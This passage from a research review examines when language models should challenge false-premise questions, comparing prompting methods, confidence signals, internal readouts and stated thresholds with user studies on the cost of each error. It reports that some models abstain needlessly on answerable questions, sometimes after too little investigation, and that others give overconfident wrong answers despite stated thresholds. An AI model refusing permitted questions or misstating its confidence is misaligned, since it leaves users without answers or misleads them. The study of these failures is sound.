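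These are rates per presupposition, and the rate per question could be worse. Wang and Blanco had GPT-4o break each question into assumptions, an average of 4.7 per question, and treated the question as faulty if any of them failed. If every question had five presuppositions, at most one of them false, and the checker made independent errors at Gemini's rates, it would wrongly challenge about 74% of sound questions. If 13% of those questions had a false premise, only about 16% of its challenges would be justified. The real result would probably be better, because many presuppositions, such as that ice cubes are made of water, are too obvious to reject.

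Wang and Blanco's results also suggest that the benefit of breaking up questions depends on the test. Without outside evidence, the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on FalseQA's invented questions from 73.8% to 82.9%, but accuracy on the real search queries in (QA)² fell slightly, from 72.3% to 71.4%. Both tests contain equal numbers of false-premise and sound questions, so neither result shows how the method would affect accuracy at a realistic rate of false-premise questions.

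### The base rate at which checking pays

Wang and colleagues' results on Syn-QA² can show how common false premises would have to be for a stricter prompt to beat direct answering. Without retrieval, Gemini 3 Flash's direct answers scored 1 on 24% of false-premise questions and 5 on the other 76%, for an average of 4.04. On sound questions, they averaged 4.65. Instructions tuned only on false-premise questions raised the false-premise average to 4.80 but lowered the sound-question average to 3.60.

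The tuned prompt therefore gains 0.76 points on each false-premise question and loses 1.05 on each sound one. If π is the base rate, the two prompts are equally good when

π × 0.76 = (1 − π) × 1.05

which gives π = 0.58. The tuned prompt wins only if more than 58% of questions have a false premise. At a base rate of 13%, it could still win if misses were bad enough. Multiplying the gain by a cost ratio r gives

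0.13 × 0.76 × r = 0.87 × 1.05

so r is about 9. Counting replies gives much the same result. In 1,000 questions at a 13% base rate, the tuned prompt would prevent about 25 misses and add about 235 false challenges.

By the same calculation, some of the other methods are much better than others, but none beats direct answering at 13% if the two errors are equally bad. PreWoMe, in the table, has the model list the question's presuppositions and then write itself feedback and guidance before answering.

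| Method (Gemini 3 Flash, Syn-QA², no retrieval) | False premises | Sound questions | Weighted score at 13% | Beats direct answering if base rate is above | Or, at 13%, if a miss is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 4.04 | 4.65 | 4.57 | – | – |
| PreWoMe | 4.80 | 4.06 | 4.16 | 44% | 5 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 4.76 | 3.87 | 3.99 | 52% | 7 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises | 4.80 | 3.60 | 3.76 | 58% | 9 |
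| Asking first if the premise is false | 4.53 | 3.03 | 3.22 | 77% | 22 |

Direct answering would score lowest of these five methods on a test made only of false-premise questions. PreWoMe would narrowly beat it if half the questions had false premises, but direct answering is clearly ahead when 13% do. PreWoMe scores at least as well as the prompt tuned on false premises in both columns, so this evidence gives developers no reason to choose that prompt, however they weigh the two kinds of error.

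Giving the model better information changes this tradeoff more than any of these prompts. Web search raised the score of Gemini's direct answers from 4.04 to 4.56 on false-premise questions and left it at 4.65 on sound ones. Gemini caught more false premises without challenging noticeably more true ones. With search available to both, the prompt tuned on false premises would beat direct answering only if more than about 80% of questions had false premises.

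Cancer-Myth is an exception to the rule that direct answering wins. Without retrieval, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question raised Gemini's score on false premises from 2.19 to 3.01, while its score on sound questions fell only from 5.00 to 4.89. The tuned prompt and direct answering break even when about 12% of questions have false premises, so at 13% the tuned prompt is very slightly better. Averaged over the four retrieval settings, the two are level at 13%. The real base rate in medicine may well be above 13%, and giving extra weight to missed false premises would also favour the tuned prompt. A developer of a medical chatbot should therefore not assume that direct answering is best.

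### Challenges that models make unprompted

Models that are not told to look for errors often miss false premises but seldom challenge true ones. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, identical except that one request in each pair contained a false or faulty premise. The models detected the fault in 49.5% of replies to the faulty requests and wrongly found one in 0.55% of replies to the sound requests. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), which tests models in conversations about images, reports that they wrongly corrected about 1% of the sound turns that opened each conversation.

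The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* likewise missed most false premises but almost never refused a sound question. In all three cases, the models behave as if their threshold were high. They rarely challenge a question, but when they do, the challenge is much stronger evidence of a false premise than one from a model told to check for false premises. The table shows the share of challenges that would be right at different base rates if the error rates stayed the same.

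| Source of the challenge | False premises challenged | Sound cases challenged | Right at 50% | Right at 13% | Right at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's fact-checking with web search, per presupposition | 93.7% | 23.7% | 80% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini, prompt tuned on false premises, Syn-QA² | 95% | 35% | 73% | 29% | 4% |
| Gemini, direct answering, Syn-QA² | 76% | 8% | 90% | 59% | 13% |
| Models in *RPCBench* | 49.5% | 0.55% | 99% | 93% | 58% |

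If a miss and a false challenge are equally bad, a challenge is worth making when it is more likely than not to be right. When 13% of questions have false premises, challenges from direct answering and from the models in *RPCBench* meet that standard on average, but those from the two methods that make Gemini look for errors do not. At 1.5%, only the models in *RPCBench* meet it. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty. Syn-QA² includes sound questions about obscure people and facts, which are easier to mistake for false-premise questions than ordinary requests for recommendations are.

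A model that rarely challenges sound questions has room to catch more false premises, and some methods seem to do so without much loss. Nguyen and colleagues have a model answer a question from several perspectives and abstain if the answers conflict or mostly amount to "I don't know". For example, a model asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is may name only Quasimodo, the character in Victor Hugo's novel, unless it also considers the real cathedral's history.

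On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, this method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 47.6% to 96.4% and on answerable ones from 88.0% to 90.9%. Another method, in which several models check one another, had the more familiar trade-off. With Llama 3.3 70B, it raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 41.7% to 95.2% but lowered it on answerable ones from 68.9% to 51.4%. Not all of the unanswerable questions have false premises, so the gains may differ for false-premise questions alone, but the first method's results show that a model can catch more unanswerable questions without answering fewer sound ones.

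### Models released in late 2026

Published results for the newest models mostly concern missing evidence or knowledge. No published test appears to have given these models both false-premise questions and matching sound ones. *EarthRecord* (2026) comes closest to measuring both whether models abstain when they should and whether they answer when they should. It tests models that use tools to answer questions about four decades of satellite images, and for 12 of the questions the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Each model attempted every question three times. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts at those 12 questions, while the older Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5.

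Some of the newest models also abstained on many questions they could have answered. On 41 feature-recognition questions that required a map, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of attempts and was right in 98.0% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. Astra was therefore right in about 41% of all attempts and wrong in 1%, compared with 72% and 20% for Sol. If abstaining scores zero, Astra scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the reward for a right one.

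Astra seems to abstain on many questions after too little investigation. On the full set of recognition questions, it and two similar OpenAI models usually abstained after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. When they answered, they typically made five to ten calls. Astra abstained on 25 of the recognition questions in all three attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Making Astra look at the images before it abstains might therefore help more than changing its threshold.

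A newer model can be less cautious than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without outside sources. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

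## Whether models can detect a false premise and follow a stated threshold

A threshold works only as well as the score separates false-premise questions from sound ones. If both kinds get similar scores, lowering the threshold makes the model challenge more of both. Researchers measure this separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false-premise question gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how common false-premise questions are, so when they are rare, a model with a good AUROC can still be wrong in most of its challenges.

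### What the models' confidence reveals

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured the AUROC of several signals in five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models are small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The sample contained 1,000 questions from CREPE, the collection of real forum questions, and half of them had a false presupposition.

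The usual signal is confidence, the probability a model assigns to the words of its own answer. Wagner also asked each model whether it could answer the question, whether its answer was true and whether the question had a false premise. Wagner then trained simple classifiers, labeled "internal readouts" in the table, on the models' internal activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes a question.

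| Signal | AUROC on CREPE across the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Asking whether the model can answer | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Classifier that sees only the question's words | 0.59 |
| Internal readouts | 0.69 to 0.78 |

Confidence was close to useless for detecting false premises, because it was about as high for false-premise questions as for sound ones. Asking about the premise helped a little in four of the models, but did slightly worse than chance in the fifth, Qwen2.5 3B, which classified nearly every question as sound. Qwen2.5 7B did better, but it still gave false-premise questions an average probability of 0.84 of being sound, compared with 0.93 for sound ones.

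The internal readouts did better than any of the questions put to the models, and the best one simply compared the average activations for the two kinds of question. Model size made little difference, as the best readout scored 0.74 in the smallest model and 0.78 in the largest. Wagner does not claim that the pattern holds for much larger models. An internal readout also requires the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally give their customers.

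These results are a problem for the rule that a model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because ordinary confidence seems to reflect whether the model knows the answer but not whether the premise is true. Wagner shows this with SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Gemma 2 2B was no less confident about the unanswerable questions than about the answerable ones it got wrong. On a standardised scale, its confidence averaged −0.05 for unanswerable questions, −0.23 for wrong answers to answerable questions and 0.77 for correct answers.

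The internal readout had the opposite pattern. It averaged 0.90 for correct answers, 0.86 for wrong answers and −0.90 for unanswerable questions, so it separated unanswerable questions from the rest but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A system that must avoid both giving wrong answers and answering unanswerable questions needs both signals.

### Why other tests give higher scores

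The internal readouts reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, but much of that performance may come from detecting the subject and style of the questions rather than whether they were answerable. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical. A classifier that used only the words of the question, with no language model, scored 0.87. The same method scored only 0.59 on CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum.

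Wording is only part of the explanation. Readouts trained on SelfAware and then applied to CREPE still scored 0.65 to 0.70, although the two sets have little in common. Wagner concludes that the models have some general internal sign that a question is faulty, but a much weaker one than the SelfAware scores suggest.

Confidence also looks much better at detecting false premises on some tests than on others. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries, the model's confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. An invented name gives the model a reason for low confidence that familiar names like Curie and uranium do not. Few false premises on the forum are about whether something exists, so a developer who tested confidence on invented names would greatly overestimate how many it could catch there.

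The 0.90 comes from one model, and the real countries in the test were well known. Confidence might be worse at distinguishing invented countries from obscure real ones, since the models in Jung and Gonen's tests treated rare and invented concepts much alike. Unfamiliar names also do not always make a model less confident. Wagner separately tested two small models on real countries they had little knowledge of, such as Nauru. Output uncertainty gave almost no indication that a country was beyond the model's knowledge (0.42 to 0.55), but the internal readouts did indicate it (0.80 to 1.00).

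### What an AUROC of 0.78 is worth

An AUROC can be translated into error rates if the scores for each kind of question follow bell curves of the same width. Real scores will not fit this exactly, but the estimates give an idea of what each signal could achieve. The table assumes a base rate of 13% and sets the threshold where errors do the least total harm. Each cell gives the share of false premises challenged, then the share of sound questions challenged.

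| AUROC | Example | Equal costs | Miss 4 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Best result from asking about the premise, CREPE | 0.3%, 0.04% | 30%, 13% |
| 0.78 | Best internal readout, CREPE | 12%, 1% | 53%, 15% |
| 0.90 | Confidence, invented countries | 44%, 3% | 73%, 12% |
| 0.98 | Internal readout, SelfAware | 79%, 2% | 90%, 5% |

If a miss and a false challenge are equally bad, the best readout on CREPE would justify challenging only about one false premise in eight. A lower threshold would catch more false premises, but the extra false challenges would outweigh the benefit. Asking the model about the premise would almost never provide the likelihood ratio of 6.7 needed to justify a challenge at this base rate. At a base rate of 1.5%, even the readout would almost never justify a challenge.

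With signals this weak, the relative harm of the two errors matters a great deal. If a miss is four times as bad as a needless challenge, the best threshold on the readout would challenge about half of all false premises, but also 15% of sound questions. A much better signal, such as one with an AUROC of 0.98, would catch most false premises under either assumption.

### Checking only the suspicious questions

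Wagner also tested whether an internal readout could make a model's challenges more selective. Llama 3.1 8B, the first model tested, received 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from the part of the CREPE sample not used to train the readout. With an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. Some of its objections were plainly false, such as its claim that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

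The instruction made the model more willing to object but not much better at judging premises. Qwen2.5 7B did even worse. It challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions, so its objections did not indicate which premises were false.

Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the readout scored as most suspicious and used the ordinary prompt for the rest. Llama challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. Choosing the same number of questions at random gave rates of 26% and 20%, so the improvement came from the readout and not just from giving the instruction less often.

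Wagner says this roughly tripled the precision of the challenges, meaning the share of them that were right. The reported rates imply a smaller gain, from 56% to 75%, though the likelihood ratio of a challenge more than doubled, from 1.3 to 3. Precision also looks high because half the questions in the sample had false premises. The next table shows what precision would be at other base rates if the models' error rates stayed the same.

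| Model and policy | Right at 50% | Right at 25% | Right at 13% | Right at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction on every question | 56% | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama, instruction when flagged | 75% | 50% | 31% | 4% |
| Qwen, instruction on every question | 49% | 25% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen, instruction when flagged | 72% | 46% | 28% | 4% |

At the forum's base rate of about 25%, half of Llama's selective challenges would be right, so if both errors are equally bad, the selective policy would do no better than never challenging a premise. If only 13% of questions had false premises, the policy would catch about 55 of them in 1,000 questions and wrongly challenge about 122 sound ones. It would then be worth using only if a miss were more than 2.2 times as bad as a false challenge. Giving the instruction on every question would be better than the selective policy only if a miss were at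 least about nine times as bad.

These figures are rough because the test was small. Given sampling error alone, the likelihood ratio for Llama's selective challenges could be from about 1.8 to 4.9. At a base rate of 13%, that means between 22% and 42% of those challenges would be right. If false premises were rarer and an operator still flagged 35% of questions, more of the flagged questions would be sound, and precision would fall below the figures in the table.

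A model can spot a false premise and still explain the error incorrectly. Wagner used an automatic check to compare the models' objections with the corrections recorded in CREPE. When Llama received the instruction with every question, only 53% of its explicit objections to false premises passed. Some of the others may have been correct but worded differently. If the same share of its selective challenges to false premises passed, only about one in six of all its selective challenges would both identify a false premise and correct it properly at a base rate of 13%.

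### Separate limits for the two errors

An operator can also limit the rate of each type of error and let the model answer as often as the limits allow. Wagner's version of this policy uses two thresholds, so the model answers only if the internal readout suggests the question is answerable and the confidence score suggests the answer is right. One limit applies to the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers. The other applies to the answerable questions it would get wrong, and limits the share of those that it answers anyway.

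Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of SelfAware questions, checked them on a second and measured the results on a third. The limits were 15% for unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers, with 90% confidence that both held. Llama 3.1 8B met both limits while answering 12 of the 16 test questions it could answer correctly. With the confidence signal alone, it also met them but answered only 5. A single score combining both signals did slightly better, at 13, but did not show how much each signal reduced each risk.

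Only two of the five models met both limits with the two-threshold policy, and none did when the wrong-answer limit was 30% or lower. The models got most of the answerable questions wrong, but each set used to check the thresholds contained only about 20 of those mistakes, too few to show that a model met a tighter limit. The wrong-answer limit is also less demanding than it sounds, since a model can meet it while answering up to half of the questions it would get wrong.

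When the base rate is uncertain, a limit on the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers has an advantage over Dong and Shinnou's limit on errors among all answers, because it does not depend on how many questions are unanswerable. It still relies on the unanswerable questions in deployment being as hard to detect as those in the test.

On CREPE, Wagner applied a single limit, allowing each model to answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. Four of the five models met it, and in the final test they answered 7% to 9% of those questions, but only 9% to 25% of questions with sound premises. The threshold had to be very strict because the readout separates the two kinds of question poorly.

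Even Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the four, would be an unhelpful assistant at these settings. If 13% of 1,000 questions had false premises, it would avoid about 120 misses but decline about 650 sound questions. That would be better than answering everything only if a miss were more than five times as bad as needlessly declining a question.

Whether a model could meet the limit depended partly on how the questions happened to be divided. Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions for each of the four models, and each model met the limit in only about half of them. When a model passed this check, it rarely exceeded the limit in the final test, so the guarantee seems sound. But an operator with a few hundred labelled questions may find that no threshold qualifies.

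### Why models answer despite an internal warning

It is not obvious why a model would answer a question if its activations contain a sign that the question is unanswerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using open questions with no definite answer, reading passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

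Just before writing its first word, a model scores every word it might write. The researchers took the highest score for a word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive margin suggests the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so it did reflect whether a question had an answer. But it still stayed positive for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, and individual models ranged from 11% to 41%.

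To find out which components were responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each one. They set the dials so that the model answered answerable questions and abstained on the others, then applied pressure to turn every dial up or every dial down. The components that mattered to the decision were those whose dials resisted this pressure, and they made up a median of only 5% of each model.

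The components that favoured answering tended to come early in the model's sequence of processing steps, and those that favoured abstaining came later. By then, the lean towards answering was often too strong for the later components to reverse. Multiplying the abstaining components' output by as much as 1,000 hardly reduced unsupported answers, while multiplying the answering components' output by 10 almost eliminated needless abstentions.

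Training a small classifier on the components' activity worked better than amplifying that activity. The classifier made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did, and it reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. This suggests that the model sometimes fails to abstain because it doesn't use information it already has.

None of the three question sets was built to test the kind of false premises found in forum questions, so the gains may not carry over. On those forum questions, Wagner's readouts reached only 0.78 at best. Using all the information inside a model would help, but models seem to hold much less of it for CREPE questions.

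### Responding to a stated threshold

A model with a good estimate of its chance of being right must still compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested this step with 1,000 short factual questions on 12 checkpoints of four small open models, saved at three stages of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The questions all had answers, so the results don't show how well models detect false premises.

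The prompt stated a threshold t, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. For half of the questions, Moon also tried a version with an extra line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rates for those questions.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

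At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a model following the rule would have abstained at least as often at the higher threshold. Without the line, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points. A developer who tested only one threshold with the extra line might conclude that the models were following the rule, when they were mostly responding to being offered the option to abstain.

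A model that already abstains on 93% of questions at t = 0.5 has little room to abstain more. But the threshold also had little effect on four other open models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line. Their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Changes in wording had much larger effects. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A request to say "I don't know" when unsure, with no threshold, led to 55%.

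The models might have failed because they could not estimate their chance of being right. To rule this out, Moon gave them the probability. Each prompt contained the model's own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and a request to either give that answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

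Two larger models did better on this exercise, with Qwen3 14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points, so being able to compare two numbers in a prompt was evidently not enough for them to follow the threshold.

Training on the rule brought only limited improvement. Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen in training, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds instead of two removed this reversal. But when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, both versions answered over 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, compared with 5% or fewer without that request. An operator who asks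 for short replies could therefore undo such training by accident.

### The same test on frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four larger commercial models the SimpleQA questions with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. All four abstained more as the threshold t rose, though not by enough. The table gives their average scores, where abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, 3 or 9 points depending on t.

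| Model | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, every model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. At 0.9, where each mistake loses 9 points, every model averaged −1.01 or worse, so at most 80% of any model's answers were right, even though the prompt had told it to answer only if it was at least 90% likely to be correct.

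Moon tested the final versions of the four small models on a sample of similar questions. These models also scored below zero at both thresholds, but none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. The frontier models' main problem seems to be overconfidence, whereas the small models barely changed their behavior in response to the threshold in the prompt.

If a model's abstention rate rises steadily with the stated threshold, an operator can compensate for overconfidence by stating a higher threshold than intended, using tests to find the right one. This will not work if the abstention rate stays flat. The operator may also need to test low thresholds separately, because models can abstain too often there. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

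GPT-6 Astra abstained often in *EarthRecord*, which suggests that models newer than these four may not share their overconfidence. SimpleQA consists of ordinary factual questions, so a model that follows a stated threshold well on it could still answer false-premise questions with high confidence.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can have a separate program apply the threshold instead of relying on the model to follow it. Moon's calibrated thresholds worked this way. Each model answered every question and judged whether its answer was correct, and the program released the answer only if the calibrated probability was above t. With this method, raising t can never increase the number of answers released.

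With calibration on the same set of questions, the program released 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Those answers were 71%, 82% and 89% accurate, respectively. Models that applied the rule themselves, and could say "I abstain", answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The program scored clearly higher at 0.5, mainly because it released many more answers that were likely to be right. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both methods scored about the same as abstaining on everything.

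The advantage depends on having enough suitable labels. A threshold calibrated on TriviaQA could do worse on PopQA than always abstaining. For OLMo 3 7B at t = 0.75, calibrating with 100 labelled questions did worse than always abstaining, while calibrating with 200 did slightly better.

The choice of signal is a bigger obstacle to detecting false premises than the number of labels. In Moon's 12 checkpoints, asking a model whether its answer was correct separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.83. Wagner asked much the same question of models that had answered questions from CREPE, and their responses separated questions with a false premise from questions without one with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.58. An external threshold on that signal would reliably apply the operator's rule but let most false premises through, unless it was so strict that it also blocked most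 questions without one.

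## What each kind of error costs users

The rule for when to challenge a question depends on how harmful each kind of error is relative to the other, and we can't measure that by counting questions. Researchers have measured parts of each harm, usually in experiments on slightly different problems, and have assumed the rest.

### What a correct challenge is worth

Kim and colleagues counted failed presuppositions and also tested which replies people prefer when a presupposition fails. They chose 100 unanswerable questions for which two of them had independently and confidently identified a failed presupposition as the cause, and compared four replies to each. The first reply was only that the question was unanswerable. The second named the presupposition that the system could not verify. The third gave a random sentence from a related Wikipedia page as the reason, to check that people weren't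 simply choosing longer replies. The fourth came from a system that searched all of Wikipedia. For example, when asked where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, that system returned a sentence about a gnome whose owner had decided not to sell it on eBay.

Five raters compared every pair of replies to every question, making 3,000 judgements in total. They could also mark both replies as good or both as bad. They preferred the reply that named the failed presupposition to each of the other three, by an especially wide margin over the bare "unanswerable".

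A correct challenge therefore serves the asker better than a bare refusal, because it explains why the question has no answer. It also makes a miss worse by comparison, because the asker loses a more useful reply. In the earlier example, where a justified challenge was worth +1 and a miss −3, the threshold was 0.33. If the model could offer only a bare "unanswerable" worth 0, the gap between a correct response and a miss would be 3 instead of 4, and the threshold would rise to 0.40.

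The study did not measure how much a false challenge harms users. All 100 questions had a failed presupposition and the explanations identified it correctly, so the raters never saw a reply that disputed something true. They also reported only which reply they liked, not what they believed after reading it.

### What a miss does to the asker

*You Always Get an Answer* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people accept an invented answer. The 54 participants, mostly researchers and engineers, chatted with an AI character built from a survey of about 10,000 Americans and answered seven questions about its views. The survey didn't cover one of the topics, the use of generative AI in social media writing, so the right response to that question was "No answer".

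The character invented a plausible answer for 28 participants, and 16 of them (57%) then got the question wrong. Of the 26 who received no invented answer, only one got it wrong. The difference of 53 percentage points measures the harm done by the invented answer, though the question lacked data and did not have a clearly false premise. Participants also saw "No answer" listed as an option, a hint that ordinary chatbot users don't get.

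An answer that confirms a mistaken belief may also make it last longer. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested chatbots that asked witnesses misleading questions about a robbery. One chatbot, which used a language model, also confirmed and elaborated on false details in the witnesses' replies. Witnesses who talked to it formed nearly three times as many false memories as a control group, and about 1.7 times as many as witnesses who answered a questionnaire with misleading questions. A week later, 36.8% of responses in the language-model group still reflected false memories. However, the misleading details came from the interviewer, whereas a person who asks a false-premise question usually already believes the premise.

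In medicine, the evidence is about what people say they would do. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had an older language model answer them too. Four physicians reviewed the model's answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. Across three experiments with 300 people in total, participants rated these low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers and said they would be very likely to follow them. When asked who had written an answer, they were right only about half the time.

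One of the questions had a false premise. It asked whether medical marijuana interacts badly with two drugs and a pacemaker that "performs" 87% of an elderly person's heartbeats. The doctor explained that pacemakers do not perform heartbeats but send small electrical shocks to the heart muscle. The model said that research was limited and advised consulting a healthcare provider, without mentioning the mistake. The omission probably did little harm, because the advice was sensible either way. A patient who still believes that metformin is banned might stop taking it, which would be far worse, but Shekar and colleagues did not track what people went on to do.

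Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a larger medical study, in which the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and collaborators ran more than a million prompts through nine models. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media posts. This is evidence that misses happen in medicine, but the study measured only the models' errors, so the harm to patients remains an assumption.

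### What needless abstention costs

When a model says "I don't know" to a sound question, the asker loses an answer but isn't told they are wrong. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, measured how people react. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with a mixture of correct answers, deliberately false answers and either zero, two or four refusals. All the questions had correct answers, so every refusal was needless.

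The reported differences imply an average satisfaction of about 3.8 out of 5 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones, on a scale that starts at 1. Refusals without an explanation scored only 1.2. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, but they still preferred a false answer to none.

An operator therefore cannot use satisfaction to measure how much each error harms users. Wrong answers scored higher than "I don't know", so a threshold based on these scores would never make the model abstain, even when its answer was certain to be wrong. The participants rated each answer without learning whether it was true, and they did not have to act on any of them.

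Giving a brief reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals in 18 questions. With four refusals in 18, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations may stop helping once the share of questions refused reaches somewhere between 11% and 22%. Gemini challenged 35% of sound questions with the prompt tuned on false premises, which would be well past that point if people react to challenges as they do to refusals.

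Refusals did not significantly change participants' overall rating of the system, which suggests that occasional abstention does little damage to a system's reputation, at least within a session of about 17 minutes. Refusals did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate, either. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also found that users rated direct refusals far below full compliance, but it studied safety refusals, where the model could have answered.

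Abstaining too often is likely to do more harm when people need the answer for something important. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions about British public services, such as benefits, taxes and immigration. They argue that a model that abstains too often fails these users, who then have to find the information themselves. They did not measure how many people would give up or miss a payment as a result.

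The models rarely abstained, however, doing so on at most 1.6% of questions. Some of those cases may be detection errors, because the program that identified abstentions wrongly flagged about 0.7% of valid answers. Majithia and colleagues conclude that models should admit their limits more often, because people may act on wrong information about the law or their entitlements without discovering the mistake.

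The scoring counts a reply that corrects a premise as an abstention, but counts an answer with a disclaimer as an answer. If someone asks how to renew a permit that the government has abolished, the correction is the useful reply. A public service that set its threshold by the abstention rate alone would penalise some of its best replies.

### What a false challenge costs

A false challenge can do more damage than "I don't know" because the asker may believe it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to misleading advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions,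 it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much participants now trusted the assistant.

When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the assistant with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with a record of bad advice 21%. Without that feedback, the good adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, so they evidently had not worked out which assistant was misleading them. Overall, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

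These assistants argued harder than a model that corrects a premise in one sentence, and in one experiment a discussion was much more persuasive than just stating the answer. The questions were also difficult, and students answered only 47% of them correctly in a preliminary test. Someone who watched the news of Maduro's capture would be much harder to persuade that it hadn't happened, but someone who half remembers a true fact about a medicine may well give it up.

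*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) allows a rough comparison of the two errors. Across 3,544 cases in which an AI suggestion differed from a participant's first choice, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

Suppose challenges to premises work the same way. A correct challenge would then remove a false belief 48% of the time, and a false challenge would remove a true belief 34% of the time. Since a miss forgoes the chance to correct a false belief, it is about 1.4 times as bad as a false challenge if all beliefs matter equally. This estimate leaves out the invented detail that a miss adds and the answer that a false challenge withholds. The ratio of 1.4 is still far below the ratio of about nine at which Gemini's tuned prompt would break even when 13% of questions have false premises. A ratio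 that high would have to come from how people act on the false belief.

### Two thresholds in a hospital

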